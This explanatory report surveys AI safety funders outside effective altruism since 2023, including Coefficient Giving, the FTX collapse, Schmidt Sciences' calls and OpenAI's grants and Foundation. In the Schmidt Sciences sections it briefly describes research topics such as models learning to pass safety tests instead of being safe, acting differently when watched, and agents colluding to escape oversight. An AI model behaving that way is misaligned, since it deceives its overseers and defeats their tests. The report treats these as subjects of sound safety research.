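# Funders of AI safety research outside effective altruism since 2023

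## Who paid for AI safety research before 2023, and which funders count as effective-altruist

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Its central problem is alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Much of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Researchers test these models for dangerous abilities, study how they work internally, and look for ways to supervise systems that may eventually outperform their supervisors. AI companies pay for part of this work through their own safety teams. Universities, nonprofit laboratories and independent researchers do the rest, funded largely by grants. Until 2023, most of that grant money came from a few donors with ties to the effective altruism movement.

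Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its members look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected by others, according to *Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on the movement's website. Some chose to focus on malaria nets, some on factory farming, and others on AI. Those who chose AI argue that losing control of very capable systems could harm all future generations, and that only a few thousand people work on preventing it. Their argument rests on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

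Since 2023, a science foundation, several AI companies, an industry body and the British government have started grant programmes for AI safety research. Whether these programmes could fund the field by themselves depends on how much of their money is independent of the earlier donors. To judge that, readers need to know who those donors were and what makes a funder effective-altruist.

### The early funders

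The largest of these funders was Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017), though Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its first AI safety work to 2015. The most often quoted total for its 2023 AI safety grants, about $46 million, comes from adding up entries in its public grants database. The median grant in that database was about $257,000 and the average $1.67 million, so a few large awards made up most of the total. In 2023 they included $6.9 million to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

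Coefficient often makes grants that run for several years, such as $11 million over five years to a centre at Berkeley in 2021, and the database behind the $46 million figure records the whole sum in one year. A year with a low total may therefore be a normal year for the people receiving the money. The figure also covers only work on risks from advanced AI, and leaves out work on fairness, privacy and the effects of AI on jobs.

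Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune with Skype, was the second large donor. He gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began in 2019 and uses part-time recommenders to assess applicants and propose how to divide the money. SFF gave roughly $18 million to all causes in 2022, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, a survey posted on the effective altruism movement's online forum in late 2023. In 2023, SFF gave $33 million, about $30 million of it for AI safety.

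The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It pooled money from several donors, and one body made the awards. Its median AI safety grant was only about $25,000, which suited a student changing fields or a researcher without an employer. In 2023 it granted $6.67 million, of which perhaps $4.3 million went to AI safety. The LTFF closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it.

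Together, the three gave about $80 million to AI safety in 2023, more than half of it from Coefficient. The whole field had spent about $9 million in 2017.

Some money came from other sources. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, and an anonymous cryptocurrency holder gave $15.6 million in 2021 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups. But these were single gifts, and a laboratory could not plan around them. Universities contributed staff and buildings, but many of the academic groups most closely identified with AI safety depended on EA donors. One cautious estimate put independent academic spending at around $1 million a year, with an upper bound of $64 million if loosely related work on robustness and transparency is included.

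Funders also differed in how they found projects. Coefficient mostly sought out its grantees, though it has also issued requests for proposals (RFPs), public calls that state what a funder wants to pay for and how to apply. Experiments on large models use a great deal of computing time, so some donors, mostly companies, give compute credits rather than cash. These credits are usually valued at list price.

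### The collapse of FTX

For most of 2022 the field had one more large donor, the FTX Future Fund. The philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, opened the fund in late February and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 grants for AI worth about $20 million. One estimate puts its AI safety funding through August at $32 million.

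The fund was designed to move quickly. It gave more than 100 outside people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and typically approved their choices within 72 hours. An open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks and led to 69 grants. New groups formed with this money, and some people left other jobs for it.

On 10 November 2022, the FTX Future Fund's team resigned. In an open letter reported by Fortune (2022), they referred to "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Committed money has been promised publicly, awarded money has a named recipient, and disbursed money has left the funder's account. Even disbursed grants were not always secure, since many grantees who had received money after 11 August had to return it in the bankruptcy proceedings.

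Coefficient held no FTX assets, but within days of the exchange's collapse it paused most new commitments in AI safety, biosecurity and the growth of the EA community, expecting the pause to last about a month. It reasoned that projects FTX had supported would now apply to Coefficient. With more applicants for the same budget, it would have to turn down work it would previously have funded. Its own capital had also shrunk that year as technology shares fell. It honoured its existing commitments and opened a special application for affected FTX grantees, including those who wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors.

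The funding shortage lasted well into 2023. The LTFF reported in September that it was short by $450,000 a month, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth had written in July that grantmakers who used to lack good projects now lacked money. An estimate from the same month put the main EA funders' spending on AI safety about 30% lower in 2023 than in 2022. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* doubts that figure because it seems to understate Coefficient's planned spending, but accepts that spending probably fell.

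The episode showed that seemingly separate funders depended on some of the same donors. About 40% of the LTFF's income in 2022 came from Coefficient, and the Future Fund had given Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, money to regrant. An applicant to four funders might therefore be relying on only two or three fortunes, all tied to technology shares or cryptocurrency, which fell in the same year. Staff were also scarce, which more money from the same source would not have fixed. In September 2023, Ajeya Cotra was the only grantmaker at Coefficient whose main job was technical AI safety.

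Some people in the field expected outside funding to help. In late 2023, Longview made a very rough guess that new interest in AI would bring in an extra $20 million to $100 million in donations in 2024.

### Four tests for an effective-altruist funder

There is no official list of effective-altruist foundations, and most of the foundations discussed here share some donors, staff or ideas with the movement. To classify a funder, it helps to consider where its money comes from, who chooses its grants, what criteria they use, and how the funder describes itself.

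Of these tests, the source of a funder's money matters most for judging how much the field depends on effective altruism, because money from EA donors would disappear if they withdrew. A funder's grantmakers and criteria also matter, because a foundation whose donor has no ties to the movement may still fund exactly the work the movement would have funded. Self-description is the weakest guide, since the FTX scandal gave funders a reason to avoid the label regardless of how they choose grants. A sensible rule is to call a funder effective-altruist if its donors, grantmakers or criteria come mainly from the movement, and to treat its self-description as supporting evidence.

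Coefficient Giving easily counts as an effective-altruist funder. Its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, who have worked from the start with the people behind GiveWell, and GiveWell's *Effective altruism* (2013) says that organisation is "proud to be part of" the young movement. Coefficient chooses causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, a list that differs from the movement's own by one word. The evidence on the fourth test is weaker. The November 2025 announcement of the new name does not contain the words "effective altruism", but on the same day staff assured the movement's members that the relationship had not changed and that Coefficient would keep funding the groups that help the community grow. The movement's website describes Coefficient as "inspired by effective altruism".

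UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British government's main research funder, meets none of the four criteria. Taxpayers supply its budget of around £8 billion a year. Academic reviewers judge proposals on scientific quality and fit with national priorities, and don't try to compare how much good each pound would do across every possible cause. UKRI also doesn't present itself as part of the effective altruism movement. In 2022 it announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI, with responsible and trustworthy AI as one theme alongside health, agriculture and defence.

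Tallinn is harder to classify. The introduction to *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, a conversation at the movement's own conference, calls him an effective altruist "for many years", but those are the organisers' words. SFF has no official relationship with the movement, and the person who ran it in its early years did not consider himself an effective altruist, though some of those involved had taken part in EA events. During the crisis after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, Tallinn said the episode showed that voluntary governance schemes motivated by EA were fragile. He has also given to an AI industry fund.

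Even so, SFF belongs with the effective-altruist funders. Its aim, the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, is close to longtermism, and it has often supported the same organisations as Coefficient. The case became stronger in 2026, when Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder and supplied $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main round. Someone who classifies funders only by how they describe themselves could reasonably disagree about Tallinn's share. But Tallinn was already the field's second-largest donor before any of the new programmes existed, so it would be odd to count him as new.

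Longview Philanthropy mostly directs other people's money. Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded it in 2018, and it designs giving strategies for rich donors and runs its own funds. Some of those donors may have no interest in effective altruism, so the money test alone does not settle whether Longview counts as effective-altruist. It counts because of who chooses the grants and how. Coefficient helped pay its early running costs, the Future Fund used it as a regrantor, and the late-2023 survey treats it as one of the movement's own grantmakers, though some of its clients might keep giving if the movement's main donors stopped.

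Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019 and formerly called Polaris Ventures, also counts as effective-altruist, though less certainly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform for funding AI safety projects, lists its interests as AI misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, the welfare of AI systems, animal welfare, and reason and democracy. Few foundations outside effective altruism would choose that combination. The digest names no outside donors to Macroscopic, which is not seeking any.

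Two newer funders are hard to classify because little is public about their donors. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) in 2023 to fill urgent gaps. It pools money from several donors and has raised more than $30 million. Zhang's career in finance gives little indication of where that money came from, and the fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, alongside effective-altruist donors. Halcyon Futures helps people start organisations in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity, with grants of up to $3 million for new nonprofits and investments in companies. Manifund lists Halcyon's grant sizes and results but not its donors. Both funders are best left as undetermined. A list of contributors would probably settle the question for AISTOF, because its independence from the movement depends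 on who pays into it.

The Future of Life Institute says in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that it is "not affiliated with the Effective Altruist movement or longtermism". The source of its money supports this claim. Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a gift in 2021 worth about $665 million at the time, and the institute says he attached no conditions and has no part in its decisions. However, Tallinn helped to found the institute and sits on its board, it has taken about $1.9 million from Coefficient, and its concern with extreme risks overlaps heavily with the longtermist agenda. It now gives as much prominence to harms that AI already does to children and workers. On balance, it stands outside the movement. Its grants for 2025 came to only $7.08 million, including $1 million to the media company HITRECORD, so its independent money adds less to research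 than the size of Buterin's gift might suggest.

The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin is the clearest newcomer among the doubtful cases. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million to it in September 2026, to be spent over three to seven years. He and his sister Lisa Beckers had set up its parent foundation in 2023, and she has called for "more independent capital" in AI safety. The fund's interests include loss of control and concentration of power, and it has supported Apollo Research, an evaluation group that SFF also funded. Shared concerns and a shared grantee do not make Jan Beckers an effective altruist, and nothing in the fund's description of itself identifies him as one. It is reasonable to count the fund as outside the movement unless contrary evidence appears.

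All of these classifications can be disputed, but the undecided ones involve modest sums. Manifund estimates that AISTOF gave $15 million in 2025, while Coefficient committed $351 million that year to technical AI safety, security and growing the field.

### Origin and present dependence

AI safety research might well have arisen without effective-altruist (EA) money, though more slowly and more within industry. It is hard to see what evidence could settle the question. The EA movement's own introduction presents the creation of alignment research as one of its achievements, and Coefficient says that it "jumpstarted" AI safety seven years before ChatGPT. These claims have considerable support, given who funded the early nonprofits. But Musk's gift came in the same year as Coefficient's first work on the subject, and AI companies had commercial reasons to want models that follow instructions.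 By one rough estimate, four of these companies together were spending about $32 million a year on safety staff by 2023.

The other question, and the one that matters for judging the new programmes, is whether the field could continue now if the same donors stopped giving. A field can outgrow its need for the patron who made it possible, but it can also remain dependent despite many new sponsors, if they pay only for short university projects while the old donors cover salaries, training and independent laboratories. Independence depends largely on follow-on funding, which lets a project or team continue after its first grant ends. If a new programme awards a single round of grants and closes, its grantees have to look to the earlier funders for their next grant.

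Classifying a grant also requires checking where the money came from, because the named funder may not have supplied all of it. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research across 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Coefficient.

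## Schmidt Sciences

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy founded the nonprofit Schmidt Sciences in 2024 and provide its money. It funds research in AI, astrophysics, the biosciences, climate and space. Neither its money nor its method of choosing grants comes from effective altruism, although its advisory board includes people from the effective-altruist side of AI safety. Staff and outside reviewers judge proposals much as a research council would. One of their criteria is "cost effectiveness", a common term in effective altruism, which here means only that the budget should be reasonable for the planned work.

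Safety is a small part of the foundation's work on AI. A larger programme, AI2050, gives fellowships to researchers whose projects could help AI benefit humanity by mid-century. In December 2024 Schmidt Sciences (2024) promised 25 fellows up to $12 million. The next round awarded more than $18 million to 28 fellows, according to Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* (2025). ELLIS, a European network of AI laboratories, reports another 28 fellows for 2026. The safety programme's published awards for 2025 came to about $10 million. Manifund says the rest of the AI portfolio is mostly about making AI useful and more capable, and estimates that only two of the 11 people on the foundation's AI team work on safety.

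The fellowships also support some safety researchers. Schmidt Sciences' directory, *Awardees*, lists Stuart Russell and Dan Hendrycks under AI2050, and both are known for their work on AI risk. Schmidt therefore gives safety researchers more than the safety programme's total, but the directory doesn't include the sums needed to calculate how much more.

### From AI Safety Science to the Science of Trustworthy AI

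Schmidt Sciences announced its first safety grants in February 2025, under the name AI Safety Science. The 27 projects would develop methods for testing large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). By July the foundation put the total at more than $10 million, an average of roughly $370,000 per project. That is enough to pay a few doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers for a year or two.

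Schmidt Sciences makes an economic argument for paying academics. AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, but they have less reason to pay for basic science that benefits everyone, including their competitors. The foundation's *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* calls such science a global public good and concludes that philanthropy should pay university and nonprofit researchers to do it.

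Academics also need access to large models and the computing power to experiment on them. The Center for AI Safety supplied computing time for the first cohort and OpenAI gave access to its models, as Carnegie Mellon University also reported. The programme had its own donor but still relied on a nonprofit that Coefficient had funded and on a company whose products the grantees might have to criticise.

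The recipients held very different views of AI. They included Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Quebec, who has warned of catastrophic risks, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, another recipient, sits on OpenAI's board. Daniel Kang and Bo Li, computer scientists at the University of Illinois, each lead one of the 27 projects (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*). This range of views strongly suggests that Schmidt Sciences was not looking for grantees who shared the longtermist view of AI.

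Many of the 27 projects concern the quality of tests. One uses interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to look for signs that a model scored well on a benchmark because the questions were in its training data, a common problem. Another, OpenAgentSafety, measures and tries to reduce the harm that AI agents can do. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, so their mistakes can have consequences beyond a bad answer.

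In March 2025 the foundation opened a second call, on inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Developers had found that models performed much better when they first worked through a problem in written steps. Supervisors might also be able to read these steps, known as a chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions, but this works only if the steps reflect how the model reached its answer. Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) offered up to $500,000 per project for 12 to 18 months. Applicants first sent an idea of no more than 500 words, and the foundation invited some of them to write full proposals.

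Manifund counts 21 projects in this second cohort. Aylin Caliskan, co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, apparently leads one of them with a $300,000 grant. She is studying when, why and how language models show motivated reasoning, in which a preferred conclusion shapes the argument for it. The project aims to make models' reasoning more accurate, transparent and fair, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). Another project looks for Hawthorne effects in reasoning models. In people, this effect is the tendency to behave differently when they know someone is watching. If models do the same, a good result in a safety test may not carry over to ordinary use.

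The foundation has not published a total for the second cohort. At the ceiling of $500,000 each, its 21 grants would total $10.5 million, and at the size of Caliskan's grant they would total $6.3 million. The programme page lists both cohorts by title but does not describe their results. It is early to expect many results from the second cohort, since universities began announcing those awards only in March 2026.

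By then the programme had become the Science of Trustworthy AI. The research the foundation asked for had moved towards the traditional concerns of alignment, although the new name sounds closer to its general interest in useful AI. The first cohort mostly worked on testing language models, and the 2025 call excluded broad alignment theory and catastrophic risk unless they bore on inference-time compute. In 2026 the foundation organised its call around misalignment, with the aims of controlling risks and enabling "trustworthy deployment".

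### What the research agenda asks for

Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), the research agenda for that year's call, compares frontier AI development to alchemy. Developers add data and computing power, train for longer and hope the model turns out well. They can predict little about what it will do in new conditions.

The agenda defines a model's goal as whatever the model reliably steers towards across different situations, judged by its behaviour. A model can have a goal in this sense without planning, if it has merely learned a crude rule of thumb. The agenda distinguishes two ways the goal can go wrong. In misspecification, developers train the model on an objective that does not capture what they want. In underspecification, many different solutions satisfy the objective during training, and the model learns one that fails elsewhere. For example, it might learn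 to pass safety tests instead of being safe, and nobody would see the difference until it faced a situation where the two required different behaviour.

The first of the agenda's three aims is to explain and forecast such failures. Researchers would study which changes in a model's circumstances trigger them, and whether they grow with the model's size or autonomy. They would also look for early warnings, such as patterns during training that predict misbehaviour after release.

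The second aim is to improve tests and remedies. A test has construct validity if it measures the property it claims to measure, and predictive validity if its results predict behaviour in real use. The foundation wants tests that have both and stay informative even when developers train their models to pass them. Remedies can fail in a similar way, because a model may learn to give acceptable answers while the tendencies behind them stay the same. The foundation therefore favours methods that change what a model learns and not just its answers.

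The third aim concerns systems that people cannot easily supervise. One part is amplified oversight, or helping a weaker supervisor check a stronger system. Two models might argue opposite sides of a question in front of a less capable judge, or a supervisor might divide a task into pieces small enough to verify. Most earlier work on these schemes was theoretical, and the foundation wants experiments that show when they fail. The other part covers groups of agents, which could collude to escape oversight or pass an error through a network even though each agent seems safe by itself.

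Much of this would be familiar to Coefficient's grantees, and Schmidt Sciences also posted the call on LessWrong, a forum many alignment researchers use to discuss their work. The overlap makes the programme more useful as a possible replacement for effective-altruist funding, at least for technical research, because a university group could take the same question to either funder. It also means the new donor has brought fewer new ideas than one might expect.

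### The call for proposals in 2026

The trustworthy AI call offered much larger grants than before, for projects of one to three years. Schmidt Sciences set one tier at up to $1 million and another at $1 million to $5 million or more, and said it was most interested in the larger tier. A single $5 million grant would equal about half the total the first 27 projects received. For these grants, the foundation prioritized projects that were a main focus for the lead researcher and preferred collaborations between laboratories. It was also considering grouping projects on superhuman oversight to speed up the experiments.

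Researchers at universities, national laboratories, institutes and nonprofit research organisations anywhere in the world could apply, alone or in teams. They could request money for computing time or time on the foundation's own machines. The foundation also offered software engineers, credits for companies' models, and meetings with other grantees. This support was broader than the first cohort's and relied less on help from one nonprofit and one company.

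Reviewers assessed each proposal's scientific quality, likely impact, feasibility, team, budget and fit with the agenda. The foundation also listed common reasons for rejection, such as lacking a core focus or promising to "explore" a subject without naming experiments. Applicants proposing a new benchmark had to argue credibly that it measured something real. Applicants also had to explain what the field would learn if the project failed.

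A separate call on interpretability closed on 26 May 2026, nine days after the trustworthy AI call. According to Manifund, Schmidt's interpretability page no longer mentions a future funding round. It describes a competition between red and blue teams, run with David Bau of Northeastern University and the research project NDIF, and gives no way to apply.

### The joint call on multi-agent safety

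Schmidt Sciences issued its third call of 2026 with Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm Google.org, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a British nonprofit. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million in funding on 11 June.

The call responded to a change in how people use AI. Companies are starting to release agents that negotiate and trade with other companies' agents, but most tests examine one model at a time. Rohin Shah, who directs DeepMind's work on the safety of very capable AI, sees a new class of risk in agents that act without human oversight and take instructions from each other, according to an article that The Living Library excerpted.

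The funders asked for work in four areas: building simulated markets and other test environments; studying how a group's abilities and failures differ from those of its members; looking for weaknesses in the systems that let agents establish an identity, build a reputation and make commitments; and developing ways to monitor large groups of agents and limit the harm they do.

Grants ran for one or two years. The smaller tier offered up to $300,000 for exploratory work, and the larger offered $300,000 to $1 million. Schmidt Sciences managed the applications, but any of the partners could fund a winning project and add its own conditions. The partners have not published how much each would contribute, so Schmidt's share of the $10 million fund is not publicly known.

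The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* required applicants to show why commercial interests were unlikely to solve their problem. If reviewers apply this criterion strictly, the grants should not simply replace what DeepMind, one of the funders, would itself spend on research it might need for its products. The money is still closely tied to Google, since DeepMind and Google.org belong to its corporate family and Eric Schmidt used to run the company. Only ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation are outside that group, so the call reduces dependence on effective altruism more than it reduces dependence on the AI industry.

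### Late decisions and yearly payments

Schmidt Sciences had promised decisions on the trustworthy AI and interpretability calls in summer 2026, and on the joint call in autumn. Manifund had found no named recipients from any of the three by 1 November, and none had appeared by early December. By then, applicants to the trustworthy AI call had waited more than six months without a public result.

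The foundation may have already told some winners of its 2026 calls privately. Its second cohort also became public slowly. The foundation had asked those applicants whether they could start in the third quarter of 2025, but their awards became public through university announcements in March and April 2026. Until the new awards are public, other funders cannot see which projects Schmidt has already funded, and nobody can check whether the foundation followed through on its preference for large grants.

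The cause of the delay is unclear. A general halt to the foundation's grants seems unlikely, since the AI2050 awards came out on time. Kohlhaas (2026) reported three of them on 14 October in *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*. Michael Belinsky, who had launched the safety programme, left in July, and two of the decisions were due that summer. His departure may have slowed them, but there is no public evidence that it did. Larger grants to several laboratories at once would also take longer to negotiate.

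The size of the programme in 2026 is largely a guess until Schmidt Sciences announces the awards. Manifund estimates $20 million, twice the 2025 figure, but does not base this on a published total for the three calls. Eric Schmidt also helped pay for OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, and Schmidt Sciences has joined the British government's Alignment Project, but those are separate programmes with their own selection, so they do not show how large this one is.

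Schmidt Sciences pays for large projects through a series of one-year gifts, and it decides on each further year after reading a progress report. Under the rules for the joint call, later payments "are not assured". A grant of $3 million over three years could therefore mean $1 million at first, with the rest depending on results and "other factors". This lets the foundation stop funding failing projects, which is sensible in a field that changes quickly, but it is awkward for a laboratory that wants to hire someone for three years. If a university requires the full cost of a postdoctoral post in advance, the foundation can pay for several years at once.

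Recipients outside the United States may wait even longer. Before it pays a foreign institution, the foundation needs confirmation that the institution counts as a charity under American law. The foundation pays for this review, which can take up to 90 days.

### What a science foundation leaves out

These rules suit a professor with a laboratory. Grants can pay for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers, equipment and computing, and the university already provides office space, payroll and accounting. The foundation limits indirect costs, which cover such overheads, to 10% of a grant, far below what many American universities charge on federal grants. A university can cover the difference from other income, which a young nonprofit may not have.

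Established nonprofit laboratories can still win awards. The directory of safety awardees includes Owain Evans, who runs the nonprofit Truthful AI. But awards pay for defined projects, so they will rarely help an organisation through its first year, before it has staff or a research record. The 2025 call also counted an applicant's track record among its criteria. For-profit companies cannot lead a project in the joint call, although they may take part as partners. A founder with a plan for a new safety organisation would have a better chance with Coefficient, whose Project Tailwind offers between $200,000 and $2 million to get started.

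Policy work is even less likely to be funded. The inference-time compute call ruled out research on policy, regulation and governance. The joint call excludes lobbying and any research whose outcome is mainly advocacy for a specific policy or law. A group could use the money to study whether a safety test predicts real behaviour, but it would need another funder to campaign for a law making the test compulsory. A science foundation has good reasons for the restriction, because American tax law limits how much charities may spend on lobbying, and advocacy could cast doubt on the science.

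Individuals without an institution may apply to the joint call, but to receive the money they must join an eligible nonprofit or find a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that manages a grant on someone else's behalf. Schmidt Sciences offers nothing like the LTFF's small grants for students changing fields, and it has no open call at present. The nearest alternative is a fellowship inside the foundation's AI institute, which will pay up to three people $160,000 each in 2027. Its priorities include trustworthy AI and interpretability, and reviewers will favour applications received by 15 December 2026.

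## OpenAI's grants and the OpenAI Foundation

In December 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Eric Schmidt offered $10 million for alignment research by people outside the company. Schmidt's foundation had not yet made any safety grants. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has since become a much larger donor, with assets worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. It has pledged $25 billion to two causes, one of which includes the safety of AI models. Two per cent of that pledge, or $500 million, would exceed Coefficient's $351 million for the field in 2025. But researchers who relied on the Foundation would depend on the financial success of a company whose products many of them study.

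### The Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI had formed its Superalignment team earlier in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people, and it meant the grants to bring outsiders into that work. The announcement, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, begins with the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was then the main method of alignment. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model give more of the kinds they prefer. This works only as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If a superhuman model wrote a million lines of complicated code, nobody could reliably say whether the code was safe to run. OpenAI thought superhuman models could arrive within ten years.

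Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it was actively looking for people who wanted to work on the subject for the first time. It promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

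These terms suited different people from those Schmidt Sciences later served. Individuals could apply without a nonprofit to manage the money, and machine learning researchers with no record in safety were as welcome as established safety researchers. The smallest grant was four times the LTFF's median, so the programme was better suited to starting a research project than to spending a few months trying out the field. The budget would have covered five of the largest grants or 100 of the smallest. OpenAI did not state in the announcement how much of the $10 million came from Schmidt, so it is hard to divide the programme's funding between a private philanthropist and an AI company.

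The first topic on OpenAI's list was weak-to-strong generalisation. People will be weak supervisors of superhuman models, and their instructions and corrections will contain mistakes. A strong model trained on those corrections might copy the mistakes, or it might learn what its supervisors intended and do the task better than they could. Researchers can study this without a superhuman model by using a small model as the supervisor. They train one copy of a larger model on the small model's imperfect labels and another on correct labels, then compare the two to measure how much ability is lost through poor supervision.

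The second topic was interpretability. OpenAI suggested that one possible use was a lie detector, which would check for signs inside a model that it represented its own statement as false. The third was scalable oversight, which Schmidt Sciences later called amplified oversight. OpenAI also invited work on honesty, whether a model's written reasoning matches the process behind its answer, resistance to inputs designed to make a model misbehave, and better tests.

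The list closely followed the interests of the team that wrote it. That was partly an advantage, since the staff reading the proposals understood the problems and could recognise a good experiment. It also meant the company was paying outsiders to work on questions it needed to answer for its own products, though published results could still benefit everyone. But because the call was for technical work, it would have given little encouragement to researchers who wanted to examine how AI companies make decisions about safety.

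### Grants that depend on one team

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, five months after announcing the grants. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had both resigned, and the company moved the remaining researchers to other teams. Leike said publicly that safety had come second to new products, and he soon joined Anthropic, a rival developer. OpenAI had credited both men as contributors in the grant announcement.

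A grantee does not necessarily lose money when the team behind its grant is gone. OpenAI was solvent and growing, so its grantees did not face demands for repayment like those that followed the collapse of FTX. The damage is more likely to come at the end of the grant, when someone at the funder has to remember why the project looked promising, read its results and argue for a second payment. A student who began a one-year fellowship in the spring of 2024 would have finished it a year after the team that designed the fellowship had gone. The announcement contained no commitment to a later round in any case.

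Philanthropic programmes also close. When the LTFF did, it planned to spend its remaining $2.8 million or so on existing applicants and longtermist projects, according to Manifund. A foundation that closes one programme still has other grants to make, and its staff usually have some reason to look after former grantees. A company makes outside grants as a sideline, so if the team responsible for them disappears, it can carry on its main business without replacing that team.

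One case is weak evidence about company programmes in general, and OpenAI continued to support outside research. It gave $7.5 million to the British government's Alignment Project, and in 2026 it announced a new fellowship for individuals. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*, the fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Researchers, engineers and practitioners outside the company could apply for a stipend, technical support and access to OpenAI's models. Subjects include robustness, privacy, the oversight of AI agents and the prevention of serious misuse. Each fellow should produce something others can use, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

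The new fellowship lasts six months, half as long as the 2023 one, and ties fellows more closely to OpenAI. Students on the earlier scheme had $75,000 to spend on computing and research. Fellows in 2026 get technical help and model access from OpenAI, which may be more useful for experiments on the newest systems but is harder to take to another laboratory. Campus Technology points out that fellows in programmes of this kind usually have no authority over product releases. OpenAI did not explain how it would use their findings when deciding what to release. Six months is long enough to produce a first paper, but most fellows will not have time to establish a research group, so they will need a job or another grant by the following March.

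### How the OpenAI Foundation became rich

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and later put its commercial work into a subsidiary. According to Νιάκα's *OpenAI Foundation* (2026), it began restructuring in 2024 and finished in October 2025, after long negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. The operating company became OpenAI Group PBC (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026), a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the company through its power to appoint the directors.

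The OpenAI Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with a stake of about 26% in the company, worth $140.2 billion, and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion. These figures come from the foundation's tax return, which The New York Times obtained. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's account. The holdings made the foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation and Harvard University. Other published figures range from $130 billion at the time of the restructuring to about $180 billion a few months later, mainly because OpenAI's valuation kept rising.

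Very little of this was money the foundation could give away at once. Shares in a private company don't trade on an open market, so their value is estimated from what recent investors paid. To fund grants on the scale it has promised, the foundation will have to sell shares or find cash elsewhere. According to Inside Philanthropy, OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public but had not set a date. A listing would make it easier for the foundation to raise money. It would also mean that the value of the foundation's endowment changed daily with the share price of a company it controls.

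### The $25 billion pledge and the grants so far

In October 2025, when the restructuring finished, the foundation pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience. AI resilience is its name for work that helps society withstand the risks of AI. Fortune (2026) noted the following March that the pledge had no time frame. The foundation could spend the money over five years or over fifty, which would matter to anyone hoping to hire researchers now.

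Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, gave more detail about the plan on 24 March 2026. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, he promised at least $1 billion within a year for life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. Part of the $1 billion counts towards the $25 billion, so adding the two figures would count some of the money twice.

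The foundation's early grants had little to do with AI safety. In December 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 community groups in the United States, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. That was almost all of the about $41 million in grants reported on its 2025 tax return. Manifund lists the foundation's AI safety giving for that year as zero.

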